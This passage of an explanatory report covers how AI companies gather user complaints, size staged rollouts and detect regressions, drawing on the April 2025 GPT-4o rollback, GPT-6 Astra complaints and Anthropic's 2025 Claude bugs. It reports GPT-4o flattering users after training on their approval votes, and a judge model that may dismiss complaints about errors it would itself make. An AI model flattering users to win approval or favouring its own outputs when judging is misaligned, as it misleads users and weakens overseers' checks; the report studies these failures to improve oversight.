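The paper is inconsistent about the smaller model's results on planted errors. Elsewhere it gives 42.7% without feedback and 77.9% with it, but feedback improves the results in both sets of figures.

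The last column covers only cases where the revision made with feedback fixed the problem and the other revision did not, so the judge should always have chosen the fixed answer. For Gemini 3 Flash's revisions of planted errors, the judge failed to do so in 45.4% of these cases, counting ties as failures.

The judge could detect the same errors in a simpler comparison, choosing the original answer at least 96.6% of the time over a copy that differed only by the planted error. Revisions differ in many other ways, and those made without feedback contained more style changes. The judge seems to have favored these changes and missed the error.

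The results for real feedback are weaker evidence. The automatic check for a fix tested whether the new answer had addressed the user's feedback, which favors a model that has read the feedback. Agreement in the human check of those verdicts was also low, with a kappa of 0.24 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Kappa was 0.81 for planted errors. I would rely on the results for planted errors for the main conclusion and treat the 34% as a rough figure.

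The experiment also supports asking users what they expected. The smaller model fixed about 60% of answers with planted errors when told only that something was wrong, 66% when told what was wrong and 81% when told how to fix it. Repairing one answer is easier than finding a fault in a deployed system, but extra detail helps engineers for much the same reason.

### Letting a model sort the complaints

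A company that receives thousands of complaints a day will want a model to read them. The model can safely do much of the work, such as grouping similar reports, identifying each report's language and software version, and finding duplicates.

Using a model to decide whether a complaint is justified is riskier. Don-Yehiya and colleagues also used Gemini 3 Flash to judge the smaller model's revisions. It chose the fixed answer 87.7% of the time when it could have corrected the error without help, but only 72.2% of the time when it had needed the user's correction. The researchers tested choices between pairs of answers, not complaint sorting, but the same risk probably applies there. A sorting model may dismiss complaints about errors it would have made itself, especially if it is the new model or closely related to it.

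So the company should let the model rank complaints but not close them, and have people read a random sample of those it ranks lowest. The company can also ask the model narrower questions, often taken from the complaint itself. "Does this command delete active accounts?" is easier to check than "Which answer is better?"

A sorting model could also discard too much feedback as personal taste. In the real chats, a model classified 47.9% of the feedback as improving the answer for anyone asking the same question. The rest was subjective or particular to one user, such as when someone asked for a pasta recipe and later said it should be vegan. A human reviewer agreed with 86.1% of 165 such classifications. That is accurate enough for a first sort, but the company should still count the personal requests by model version. One user's request for shorter answers is a preference, but if thousands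 of users start asking for them the day after an update, the update may have made the model long-winded.

### Privacy and diagnosis

The conversation is often the best evidence of a fault, but it may also contain a medical history or a client's contract. Clicking a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button can send more of the conversation than the user realises. The Claude feedback data in *Who's in Charge?* included every earlier turn of the conversation, and Anthropic keeps such data for longer than ordinary chats. This lets researchers compare answers months apart, but a user who clicked on one bad answer may not have expected that. Many of the eBay users expected a company to receive the exchange that had caused the problem. Only two mentioned that the company might also collect data they hadn't typed in, such as their location or purchase history.

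Protecting privacy can leave gaps in the evidence. The researchers in the genetic-analysis trial chose not to read participants' conversations, so they could not tell whether a conversation without feedback fell outside the study or the participant had not sent any.

A sensible compromise is to attach technical details by default and the conversation only with the user's consent. The form can show users what they will send and let them choose between the last answer and the whole conversation. But users who refuse to share a conversation are probably more likely to have been discussing something sensitive, so engineers will see fewer faults from conversations about illness, money or grief. The company can ask those users to reproduce the fault with invented details, although this won't work for every fault.

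### The EU's monitoring duty

The EU's AI Act makes some of this work compulsory. Article 72, reproduced in activeMind.legal's *Article 72*, requires providers of high-risk AI systems to collect, document and analyse data on how those systems perform throughout their lifetime. They must use the data to check that each system still meets the Act's requirements. The data can come from deployers (organisations that use the system) or from other sources, which could include user reports, though the article does not require a feedback button. Under the Act's definition, quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *Chapter IX*, this monitoring is meant to identify any need for immediate corrective or preventive action, which would include a rollback.

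The duty depends on what the system is for. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* lists biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, law enforcement and border management among the high-risk uses. A version of a general chatbot sold for choosing between job applicants would probably be high-risk, but a general chatbot does not become high-risk just because many people use it.

The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed the main high-risk requirements. Under the final text (Council of the EU, 2026), they apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed high-risk uses and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by certain EU safety laws. The European Commission must publish guidance on monitoring plans, with a voluntary template, by 2 September 2027.

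The start date of the monitoring duty is less clear, because the Omnibus did not postpone Article 72. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* treats the duty as having applied since 2 August 2026 to AI in some regulated products. But the Omnibus did postpone both the rules for classifying a system as high-risk and the requirements that providers would monitor compliance with. The amended Act also exempts most systems already on the market when the high-risk rules begin, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. On that wording, few if any providers have to comply before the later dates. A company that updates its model every few weeks may not keep the exemption for long.

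Makers of general-purpose models have separate duties that have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Omnibus did not delay them, according to HaystackID's *Council clears the AI Act rewrite as the enforcement clock keeps ticking*. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* explains that a code of practice supports these duties and that its safety chapter includes ongoing monitoring by developers whose models pose systemic risk. That chapter covers severe, large-scale harm, so a bug that puts Korean into an English answer would be very unlikely to qualify.

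The amended Act keeps the EU's rules on personal data and confidential communications in force alongside these duties, so a provider can't treat the monitoring duty as general permission to read its users' conversations.

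## Setting the size of a stage and deciding whether to widen it

If a company gives a new model to 10,000 people and gets no complaints for two days, the model may be fine, or it may be faulty but have too few users for a complaint to be likely. The company can work out in advance how large a stage must be for a lack of complaints to be evidence that the model is fine.

### How many reports to expect

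Multiplying the number of sessions by the share that survives each step from fault to report gives the number of reports to expect:

> expected reports = sessions × share affected × notice rate × report rate

Suppose a fault affects 0.25% of sessions, or one in 400, which is about the upper limit for the language-switching bug in Codex. If half of the affected users notice the fault and 2% of those report it, users notice it in one session in 800 and report it in one in 40,000.

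The company should get one report per 40,000 sessions on average, but there is still a 37% chance of getting none in 40,000 sessions. The chance of getting no reports in *n* sessions is (1 − 1/40,000)ⁿ, which falls to 5% at about 120,000 sessions, so the company needs about that many for a 95% chance of at least one report. One report is easy to dismiss, and a 95% chance of at least five takes about 366,000 sessions.

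The answer changes a great deal with the assumptions:

| Case (all rates assumed) | Share affected | Notice rate | Report rate | Sessions for a 95% chance of one report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 0.25% | 50% | 2% | 120,000 |
| Fault that is harder to notice | 0.25% | 5% | 2% | 1.2 million |
| Rarer fault | 0.01% | 50% | 2% | 3 million |
| Cohort that has agreed to report | 0.25% | 50% | 80% | 3,000 |

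In this example, recruiting people who agree to report cuts the number of sessions by a factor of 40.

### What silence rules out

If there are no failures in *n* independent trials, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−*np*) when *p* is small. That chance drops to 5% when *np* is about 3.

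Suppose reviewers read 1,200 randomly chosen sessions and find no faults. If they would have recognised any fault in those sessions, they can put an upper bound of 3/1,200, or 0.25%, on the share of all sessions that contain one.

An absence of user reports is much weaker evidence than reading the same number of sessions and finding no fault. If 120,000 sessions produce no reports, the rate of reports is probably below one in 40,000. To estimate the rate of faults, the company has to divide by the share of affected users who notice the fault and the share of those who report it, which brings the bound back to 0.25%. On these assumptions, receiving no reports from 120,000 sessions is no stronger evidence than reading 1,200 of them and finding no fault. The company also rarely knows these two shares. If only 5% of affected users notice, the absence of reports is compatible with a fault in 2.5%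 of sessions.

The rule also requires the trials to be independent, and repeated sessions by one person often aren't. A fault that depends on someone's language, phone or settings may appear in all of that person's sessions or in none. Suppose engineers checked 120,000 sessions directly and found no fault. If every session came from a different person, the upper bound on the fault rate would be 0.0025%. If 6,000 people had 20 sessions each, and the fault affected either all or none of a person's sessions, there would be only 6,000 independent trials, and the bound would be 0.05% of users.

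This limits what a small recruited cohort can do. A hundred testers with 30 sessions each would supply the 3,000 sessions in the table. But if the fault affects one *user* in 400, there is a 78% chance that it affects none of the testers, in which case even careful reporting would not reveal it.

### Comparing two versions

Waiting for a first complaint doesn't work for a general loss of quality, because users complain about the old version too. The company has to compare the two versions, and small differences take a lot of data. Miller (2010), in *How Not To Run an A/B Test*, gives a rule of thumb for the number of observations needed in each group:

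> n = 16σ² / δ²

Here δ is the smallest difference worth detecting and σ² is the variance, a measure of how much individual results differ. For a yes-or-no measure that is "yes" with probability *p*, the variance is *p*(1 − *p*). The 16 gives about an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size δ (the test's power), with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm.

Suppose 1.0% of rated answers get a thumbs-down under the old version and the company wants to detect a rise to 1.2%. The average rate is 1.1%, so the variance is about 0.0109, and the difference is 0.002. Under the rule, each group needs about 43,500 rated answers; a more exact calculation gives just under 43,000. If users rate only 0.6% of answers, as the Google developers did, each group needs more than seven million answers in total.

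Halving the difference roughly quadruples the sample needed, so detecting a rise from 1.0% to 1.1% takes about 166,000 ratings per group. Proportional changes are much easier to detect in common events. A rise from 30% to 36% is an increase of one fifth, like a rise from 1.0% to 1.2%, but detecting it takes only about 1,000 ratings per group.

*Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework* (Zhao, Liu and Deb, 2019) describes how Uber, the ride-hailing company, organised such comparisons. In its example, the new version goes to 1%, 5%, 20%, 50% and then 100% of users, with one day for each stage. At each stage, the system or the developer can revert the change, keep the rollout at its current size or widen it. The rollout can be widened on a fixed timetable, once the sample is large enough to detect a chosen difference, or according to a running estimate of the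 risk.

Until the last stage, Uber compares the new version with an equally large control group, even when far more people are still using the old one. This avoids a misleading comparison when engineers pool data from several days. Suppose users complain more at weekends, and the new version goes to 1% of them on Friday and 50% on Saturday. Most of the new version's traffic then comes from Saturday, while the old version's comes mostly from Friday, so the new version looks worse even if the two are identical.

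Once a rollout reaches 100% of users, there is no control group left. A company that wants to catch faults that are slow to appear could keep a small random group on the old version for a few more weeks.

Comparing averages can also hide harm to a minority. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022) describes how Netflix measures the delay between pressing play and the start of a film. A new version can leave the average delay unchanged while producing more very long delays, which are worst for people with slow connections. Netflix therefore compares the whole distribution of delays. A language model's average rating might likewise go up if the model became slightly more pleasant for most users but much worse for people in distress.

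### Looking too often

If engineers check the results every hour with an ordinary significance test and stop when something looks wrong, they will get many false alarms. A 5% false-alarm rate applies to one test at a sample size fixed in advance, and each extra check adds another chance of a false alarm.

Miller describes a test of two identical versions, each with a 50% success rate, in which someone checks after every observation and stops at the first "significant" result or after 150 observations. This raises the false-alarm rate from the intended 5% to 26.1%. Johari and Pekelis (2015), in *Always Valid Inference*, call ordinary test results "wholly unreliable" when people monitor them continuously and act on what they see. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) simulated survey experiments with no real effect and tested them after every ten respondents, from 100 to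 2,500. Ordinary tests again produced far too many false positives, while tests designed for repeated checking kept the false-positive rate below 5%.

Miller's simplest advice, to choose a sample size and wait, is reasonable for testing a new logo. But a company can't let a model harm people for a week just to complete the sample. Lindon and colleagues found that Netflix's developers kept rerunning tests meant for a single use, because they wanted to catch problems early. The researchers' solution is a sequential test, which developers can check after every observation while keeping the total risk of a false alarm below a limit they choose. It usually needs more data than a single-use test to detect a small difference. The researchers also end the test when any remaining difference is too small to matter, since otherwise a test of a healthy version might never finish.

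Even a sequential test can raise too many false alarms if it treats one person's sessions as independent. Zhao and colleagues took a week of real Uber data, randomly divided users into two groups with no difference between them, and tested every hour. The uncorrected test raised too many false alarms, but three methods that allowed for repeated use brought the rate below 5%. Their preferred method divides each group's users into ten parts, recalculates the average with each part left out in turn, and uses the spread of those averages to estimate the uncertainty.

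A company can also make the opposite mistake and widen a stage because the difference is "not significant". Early in a rollout, almost no difference is statistically significant. With 5,000 rated answers in each group, an ordinary test would miss the rise in thumbs-down from 1.0% to 1.2% about five times in six. Before treating a non-significant result as good news, the company should check how large a regression the test could have detected.

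### Faults that need time

ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users in April 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Even if each of them had opened it only once a week, a 1% stage would have passed 120,000 sessions in about four hours. That is long enough to learn whether the model sometimes answers in the wrong language, but far too short to learn what happens to someone who confides in it every evening for a month.

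Adding users doesn't help reveal faults that appear only after prolonged use. A million people who use a model for one afternoon provide no evidence about its effects in the third week of use, while a few thousand who use it for a month might. Some tasks are also done only at certain times, so a fault in preparing monthly accounts may not appear during a two-week soak period.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

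Running a stage for longer or with more users helps little if the company measures the wrong thing. OpenAI ran a randomised test of its GPT-4o update with real users, and the results favoured the update, which the company had to withdraw days later.

The trouble began in training. After a model has learned from a large body of text, OpenAI fine-tunes it on examples of ideal answers and then applies reinforcement learning. In this step, OpenAI scores the model's answers with several reward signals and trains it to make high-scoring answers more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes from ChatGPT users. It also changed how the model handled memory and gave it newer data.

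Each change had looked beneficial on its own. In its account of 2 May, OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so training on their votes probably made the problem worse.

OpenAI then reviewed the candidate in several ways:

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
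| Offline evaluations | Fixed prompts on mathematics, coding, chat and personality | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly malicious use, plus subjects such as suicide and health | Did not stop the launch |
| Expert testing, or "vibe checks" | Long conversations with staff who knew how the model was meant to behave | Some testers felt that it was slightly off |
| A/B test with a small number of users | Votes, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use | Users seemed to like it |

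None of the launch evaluations specifically measured sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree. OpenAI was researching related problems but had not made that work part of the launch process. Anthropic had built a sycophancy evaluation in 2022, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation that drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

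They report that OpenAI made many versions of the update and A/B tested a handful. The winner was called HH internally. Four employees said that users preferred its answers and were more likely to return to it daily. But Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, found that it did too much to prolong conversations and gave too much praise.

The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI says that its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told the Times that the Model Behavior team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never reached the formal review. But if the employees are right, OpenAI had a specific warning about sycophancy from the people best placed to give it.

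The numbers were favourable but the testers had doubts, and OpenAI launched the new version because of the positive signals from users. Its *Model Release Notes* for 25 April described it as "more proactive and better at guiding conversations toward productive outcomes".

| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI began the rollout |
| Friday 25 April | It completed the rollout |
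| Saturday and Sunday, 26–27 April | Users complained of absurd flattery; by Sunday OpenAI knew that the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night it changed the system prompt |
| Monday 28 April | It began a full rollback |
| Tuesday 29 April | Free users had the old version back after an overnight change, and paying users were due to follow that day |

The last entry comes from a post by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, which The Decoder (2025) reported. OpenAI says the full rollback took about 24 hours because it had to keep the service stable.

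The rollback didn't remove the problem entirely. It returned users to a version from late March, known internally as GG, but Altman said "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI didn't want to go back further and lose GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. They found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, though they do not attribute these to HH, which was public only a few days.

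### Why a larger test would not have helped

A larger sample reduces random error, but it does not correct a measure that favours the wrong behaviour. Suppose flattery raises the share of positive votes from 50% to 52%. The margin of error on the difference is about 1.4 percentage points with 10,000 votes in each group, and about 0.14 points with a million. Users probably did like OpenAI's new model, and a larger test would have made the company even more certain of that.

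The A/B test also judged the model by votes, the same kind of signal it had been trained on. If training had taught the model to win approval by flattering people, flattery would also have helped it win the test. A company that uses a signal as a reward should therefore judge the resulting model partly by something else, such as whether it will tell a user that his business plan is bad.

A longer or wider first stage might not have helped much either. The users in the A/B test already had the new model, and their reactions did not stop the launch. Complaints became hard to miss only when everyone had it. Keeping the update at 1% for two weeks would have limited the harm, but OpenAI would still have needed someone to read that group's comments separately and take them seriously.

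### Should numbers overrule impressions?

There is a good case for trusting A/B test results, because they depend much less on any one person's taste than the judgments of a few expert testers do. The testers work for the same company, often share its tastes, and can't represent 500 million people. They also know the old version so well that almost any change might feel wrong to them. If a vague unease could block every release, the tester who was hardest to please could hold up useful improvements.

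Testers' impressions had also failed as a check shortly before. In its release notes for the March update, OpenAI reported that early testers found the model better at understanding what they meant. The notes do not mention any tester noticing that it was becoming sycophantic.

But the A/B test measured whether users liked the model, while the testers in April were judging whether it behaved as OpenAI intended. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out the behaviour the company wants, explicitly discourages sycophancy. High ratings did not address the worry that the model was flattering people to get them. Willison, writing on the day OpenAI published its account, thought the biggest mistake was to let evaluations and A/B tests overrule the testers.

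Holding back an update to a working product for a week would also have done OpenAI little harm, whereas launching it put at risk people who were asking for advice about their health and relationships. A tester's feeling should be enough to pause a release while someone finds out what is behind it, but not to block the model permanently. In April, a tester who said "it praises everything" could have sent both versions 200 bad business plans and counted how many each one approved. If the new version approved no more of them than the old one, the release could go ahead.

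Companies could also record expert testers' warnings and check later which ones were right. Over a dozen releases, they would learn whether such warnings justified a delay.

### A rule for widening and rolling back

OpenAI promised after the incident to treat behaviour such as deception, unreliability and personality problems as a possible reason to block a launch. It said it would do so on the basis of indirect measures or testers' impressions, even when A/B results looked good. A rule along those lines might look like this:

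| Signal | What it can do by itself |
|---|---|
| Clear regression on a safety or behaviour evaluation | Block the release |
| Several testers independently describe the same problem | Pause the release until a test confirms or rules it out |
| One credible report of severe harm | Pause the stage while people investigate |
| Sequential test shows a rise in faults beyond a limit set in advance | Trigger a rollback |
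| Users like the new version or return to it more often | Support widening, but never cancel a warning |
| No reports | Support widening only if the stage was large and long enough to make reports likely |

The company should write down the limits before the stage begins, because a team that has spent months on a model can easily explain away a bad result.

Stopping a rollout should be easier than resuming one. Several people, including the engineer on duty and the head of testing, could each have the power to pause it. Restarting could require approval, with written reasons, from a named person who is not responsible for the launch date or usage targets. OpenAI promised explicit approval of model behaviour for each launch, but didn't say in its account who gives it.

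Automatic monitoring can trigger a rollback before user complaints accumulate. In June 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to a smaller model, o4-mini, less than a week after deploying it, because its monitoring tools had detected an increase in content flags. The update was only meant to improve the length of answers. Monitoring worked in this case because OpenAI already tracked content flags, whereas in April it had no automatic check for flattery.

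A stage can safely be larger if the company can roll back quickly. If a company needs three days to recognise a fault and another day to remove it, everyone in the stage may have the faulty version for four days. At ChatGPT's size in April 2025, a 1% stage would have included about five million weekly users. The company can shorten the delay by keeping the old version running and practising the switch. It should also check that the old version is good enough to return to, which GG arguably was not.

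Changing the system prompt is faster than rolling back the model, and OpenAI sensibly did that first. But OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) notes that prompts affect a model's answers less than further training does, so a prompt change is useful as a stopgap while the rollback proceeds.

### Did OpenAI keep its promises?

OpenAI did add tests for sycophancy. The GPT-5 system card, released in August 2025, reports a score of 0.052 for the main model on an offline sycophancy evaluation, compared with 0.145 for GPT-4o (lower is better). In early A/B tests, sycophancy in a random sample of answers fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users. These A/B tests were an improvement on the April test because OpenAI used live traffic to measure sycophancy itself and not just whether people liked it.

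One reason for caution is that OpenAI also used a sycophancy score as a reward when it trained GPT-5. If the evaluations used a similar scoring method, the model may have learned to score well in ways that don't fully carry over to real conversations. Outside tests are somewhat reassuring. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Stanford psychiatrists and the non-profit Common Sense Media found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health issues, though it still missed harmful patterns that developed over long conversations.

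In October 2025 OpenAI added evaluations for emotional reliance and for conversations with people who might have delusions, psychosis or mania. It built them from cases that its existing models handled badly, so they are useful for comparing versions but don't show how often ordinary users get a bad answer. Before launching GPT-5.4, OpenAI tried to predict how often it would give disallowed answers in production. OpenAI said such estimates could indicate whether the rate would increase greatly, but warned that real use changes over time and is hard to reproduce.

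The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra is the strongest evidence that a model's behaviour can now block its launch. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), a Wall Street Journal report, explains that the model was better than its predecessors at writing and at completing difficult tasks without help, so OpenAI gave up real improvements. But OpenAI acted on test results, so the case doesn't show whether testers' unease alone would be enough. The long-running model that OpenAI paused after problems in staff use is closer to a case of acting on unease alone, because the existing evaluations had missed those problems.

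There is less evidence of the promised opt-in "alpha" phase, in which interested users would try a model and give direct feedback before launch. OpenAI said only that it planned this "in some cases", and its release notes up to August 2026 contain no mention of such a phase for ChatGPT's default models. The experimental Codex feature that came with GPT-6 Astra was opt-in, but it tested the tool's memory, and the model was already available.

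OpenAI has only partly kept its promise to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations. It now publishes notes on many small changes, and an update to ChatGPT's voice mode in June 2025 came with a list of faults, including unintended sounds that resembled advertisements. But most later notes on changes to the default model's style list only improvements.

A more serious delay began on 10 January 2026, when OpenAI reduced the time that GPT-5.2 Thinking spent on answers at two settings and accidentally reduced it at a third, called Extended. The release notes describe these changes in an entry dated 4 February, the day OpenAI corrected the mistake. For 25 days, people who had chosen Extended for more careful answers got less thinking than before, and those who noticed would have found no explanation in the notes.

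The commercial pressure behind the April decision also remained. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer version was not connecting with users. He linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

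## Telling a real fault from ordinary complaints

People complain about every popular model, even when nothing is wrong with it. If a company paused its rollout at every burst of complaints, it would never finish. But ignoring all complaints would have left GPT-4o's flattery in place. Engineers therefore need to know how many complaints they would receive if nothing were wrong.

### Why complaints rise when nothing has broken

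A launch brings in more users, and more of them write about what they see. Many start with tasks the previous model failed at, so they see a lot of failures on the first day. They have also read the announcement and seen the most impressive results other people shared, so ordinary answers disappoint them.

Users also give a better model harder work. A developer who used to ask for one function at a time may start asking for a whole payments system. If the new model fails at that more often than the old one failed at single functions, he will truthfully report a worse experience, even though the new model is better at both tasks.

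Chance also produces complaints, because language models generate text partly at random and may fail today at a request they handled yesterday. Suppose a model fails at one task in ten and a developer gives it 20 tasks a day. She will see two failures a day on average, but five or more on about 4% of days. Among 100,000 such developers, about 4,300 would see five or more failures on any given day, even if the model had not changed. If the company had released an update that morning, many of them would blame it.

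When some users post about a bad answer, others who had ignored one add their own examples, and some start checking for mistakes they would normally have missed. Users then notice and report a larger share of faults, so complaints can double while the share of faulty sessions stays the same.

New faults are also most likely at a launch, because companies often change the model, the app and the serving software at about the same time. It would therefore be a mistake to discount complaints because they follow a launch.

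### Astra in September 2026

The complaints about GPT-6 Astra show how hard it can be to separate these causes. *OpenAI着手修复GPT-6 Astra降智问题* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 快科技, reports that less than two weeks after the rollout began, early praise had given way to complaints that Astra had become stupid. Chinese-speaking users seemed to be the worst affected, and many believed OpenAI was sending their requests to a weaker model. Users elsewhere had trouble connecting. The article blames a shortage of computing power, but it relies on forum posts and gives no measurements. It also says that similar complaints appear within days of every big launch.

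Some of the complaints had a real basis. On 12 September Tibo, who leads OpenAI's work on Codex, announced several repairs that his team had made with the help of users. 财闻's *OpenAI Codex产品负责人：已修复Astra多项质量问题，今日午夜前将重置* (2026) lists three main faults:

- Some skills (saved instructions for particular kinds of task) that people had written for earlier models were starting too often or stopping Astra from checking its work.
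- An optional experiment in managing long conversations could make the model stop early or answer an old message. OpenAI turned it off and estimated that it had affected 4,000 to 5,000 users.
- Some of the engines that ran the model had the wrong settings, which measurably lowered quality for a small part of the traffic. OpenAI removed them.

The optional experiment was probably the note-keeping feature that volunteers could turn on at launch. If so, the opt-in stage exposed the problem before OpenAI could make the feature the default, which it had planned to do within weeks.

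Five thousand people are enough to fill a forum with complaints, but they are less than 0.1% of the six million active users that OpenAI had reported in July for Codex and its companion product, ChatGPT Work. A reader of the forum couldn't tell whether the fault affected one user in a thousand or one in three.

None of the three faults matches the theory that OpenAI was giving Chinese users a weaker model, though that doesn't disprove it. A complaint often combines an observation with an explanation, and engineers should check the two separately. The report "It answered a message I sent an hour ago" was useful evidence even if the user blamed a shortage of chips.

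Some users tried to test the theory. 快科技 describes a web page that gave them three challenges to put to the model and analysed its answers. The page relied on the fact that language models asked for random numbers tend to favour certain ones, which differ between models. This is better evidence than a user's impression that the model seems stupid, but users who get a worrying result are more likely to share it. If such a test wrongly flagged one user in 50 and 10,000 people tried it, 200 of them would have a false alarm to share.

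On 15 September OpenAI released a new version of the app. Some users said it helped but did not end the problem. They may have hit another fault, or they may have been noticing ordinary mistakes more often after reading about them for two weeks. After a similar investigation of Codex in 2025, Tibo reported several small faults and gradual shifts in the model's behaviour, but no single large fault.

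Users' complaints about a model can also be accurate when nothing has broken. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, found that most feedback on the November version of Astra was negative. The model could solve extremely hard problems but often misjudged what the user wanted. OpenAI's Sam Altman acknowledged at launch that the company had more work to do to make its models "nice to work with". An engineer checking the servers would find no cause for those complaints, because the users were describing the model as OpenAI had built it.

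### Claude in August and September 2025

Anthropic's faults of 2025 are the best-documented case of real faults that looked like ordinary grumbling. Three of them overlapped, as Anthropic explained afterwards:

| Fault | Began | Models and traffic affected | Ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to servers set up for conversations of up to a million tokens | 5 August | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, 16% in the worst hour on 31 August | Fix deployed on 4 September and complete on most platforms by 16 September |
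| Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, or obvious errors in code | 25 August | Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 until 28 August, Sonnet 4 until 2 September | Rolled back on 2 September |
| The most probable next token sometimes dropped out | 25 or 26 August | Haiku 3.5, and probably some Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 requests | Rolled back on 4 September for Haiku 3.5 and 12 September for Opus 3 |

For most of August only the routing error was active, and more than 99% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the right servers. The routing was also "sticky", so once a request had gone to the wrong server, the user's follow-up messages were likely to go there too. One developer could therefore get repeated poor responses while a colleague using the same model saw nothing unusual. If they compared experiences online, each would have good reason to think the other was mistaken.

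Customers who used Claude through other companies' cloud services had even less reason to believe the complaints. The misrouted share of Sonnet 4 requests peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's. The other two faults affected neither service.

Negative reports jumped on 29 August, the day of the load-balancing change that made the routing error much worse. Anthropic did not connect the two at first, because the change was routine and the company had no clear way to match reports to recent changes. It had also introduced the other two faults only a few days earlier, so the complaints described different symptoms.

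The token fault came from an older bug. Anthropic's models are too large for one chip, so the software has to compare token probabilities across many chips. To save time, it used an approximate method to find the most probable tokens. In December 2024, engineers noticed that the most probable token occasionally disappeared when the model chose without randomness, and they added a workaround. In August 2025, they traced the problem to a mismatch between 16-bit and 32-bit arithmetic, fixed it and removed the workaround. This exposed a deeper bug that sometimes made the approximate method return completely wrong results.

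### Why Anthropic's checks missed them

Anthropic released changes to small canary groups first. Its account doesn't explain why each fault got through, but the faults suggest some reasons. A canary shows how a change behaves in the system at the time, and the routing error became serious only when a later change multiplied it. The token fault appeared only with certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests processed together), and it could come and go depending on whether engineers had turned on their debugging tools. A canary with light traffic might never have produced the conditions that trigger it.

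The evaluations were too noisy to distinguish a working system from a slightly broken one. If Anthropic had sent a 500-question test through its ordinary routing in mid-August, when 0.8% of requests were going to the wrong servers, about four questions would have been misrouted. Even if that had turned four right answers into wrong ones, Claude's score would have fallen by less than one percentage point. Anthropic has since developed more sensitive evaluations and promised to run them continuously on its production systems.

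Anthropic's privacy rules also slowed the investigation, but unrestricted access to conversations would not have solved the problem by itself. An engineer reading Sonnet 4 requests at random would have found one misrouted request in every 125, and Claude's answer to it might have looked normal.

Complaints became easier to interpret once engineers knew what to look for. After confirming the token fault on Haiku 3.5, they noticed that users' complaints about Opus 3 were compatible with the same bug, and they rolled the change back there too. *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic's public log of the incident, shows the same gradual progress. On 9 September, Anthropic announced that it had resolved two faults and was still investigating reports about Opus 4.1. It added Opus 3 to the list of affected models on 12 September and closed the incident on 17 September.

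### A control chart for complaints

Factories use control charts to decide when a change in a measurement deserves attention. Engineers plot the measurement each day, draw limits on either side of its usual average, and investigate when a point falls outside them. They often set the limits three standard deviations from the average, a distance that ordinary variation seldom exceeds.

Suppose a company handles 100,000 sessions a day and normally gets 200 complaints, with a standard deviation of 15%, or 30 complaints. The upper limit is then 290. Suppose also that 5% of the sessions affected by a fault lead to a complaint. These are invented figures, but the shares in the second and last rows of the table are those of Anthropic's routing error:

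| Share of sessions affected | Extra complaints | Expected total | Standard deviations above average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 200 | 0 |
| 0.8% | 40 | 240 | 1.3 |
| 1.8% | 90 | 290 | 3 |
| 16% | 800 | 1,000 | 27 |

A day with 1,000 complaints would stand out without a chart, but a day with 240 would not, since about one day in 11 would bring at least that many even without a fault. With the small fault present, the total would exceed the alarm threshold of 290 on only about one day in 20, so the company would wait three weeks on average for its first alarm.

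More traffic doesn't necessarily make a fault easier to detect. If complaints were independent, chance alone would give a standard deviation of about 14, or 7% of the average, and that percentage would shrink as traffic grew. The rest of the 15% comes from things that affect many users at once, such as weekends, news stories and popular posts. With ten times the traffic and the same 15% variation, the small fault would add 400 complaints to a normal total of 2,000, which is still 1.3 standard deviations.

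The company can detect smaller faults by adding up the daily excess over a week. The small fault produces 280 extra complaints in that time. If the days vary independently, the weekly total has a standard deviation of about 79, so the excess is about 3.5 standard deviations, which is large enough to detect. But a popular post can also raise complaints for a week and would trigger the same alarm.

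A staged rollout offers a better comparison, because the control group sees the same news on the same days. Suppose a million sessions a day are split equally between users with and without the change. The control group sends about 1,000 complaints, and the group with the small fault sends about 1,200. If the groups otherwise differ only by chance, that difference is more than four standard deviations after one day. The comparison works best when users don't know which version they have. Otherwise, those with the new version may complain more just because they've read that it is worse.

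The groups also have to be large. In the original example, a 1% canary would have 1,000 sessions and about two complaints a day. The small fault would add one more complaint every two or three days, so engineers would have almost no chance of finding it quickly from the canary's complaints.

### Counting by symptom

A small fault is much easier to see when its symptom is unusual. Suppose only two of the 200 ordinary complaints each day mention strange characters. If a fault puts Thai or Chinese text into English answers in 0.8% of sessions, and everyone who complains about it mentions the characters, the daily count of such complaints rises from two to 42, while the total rises only from 200 to 240.

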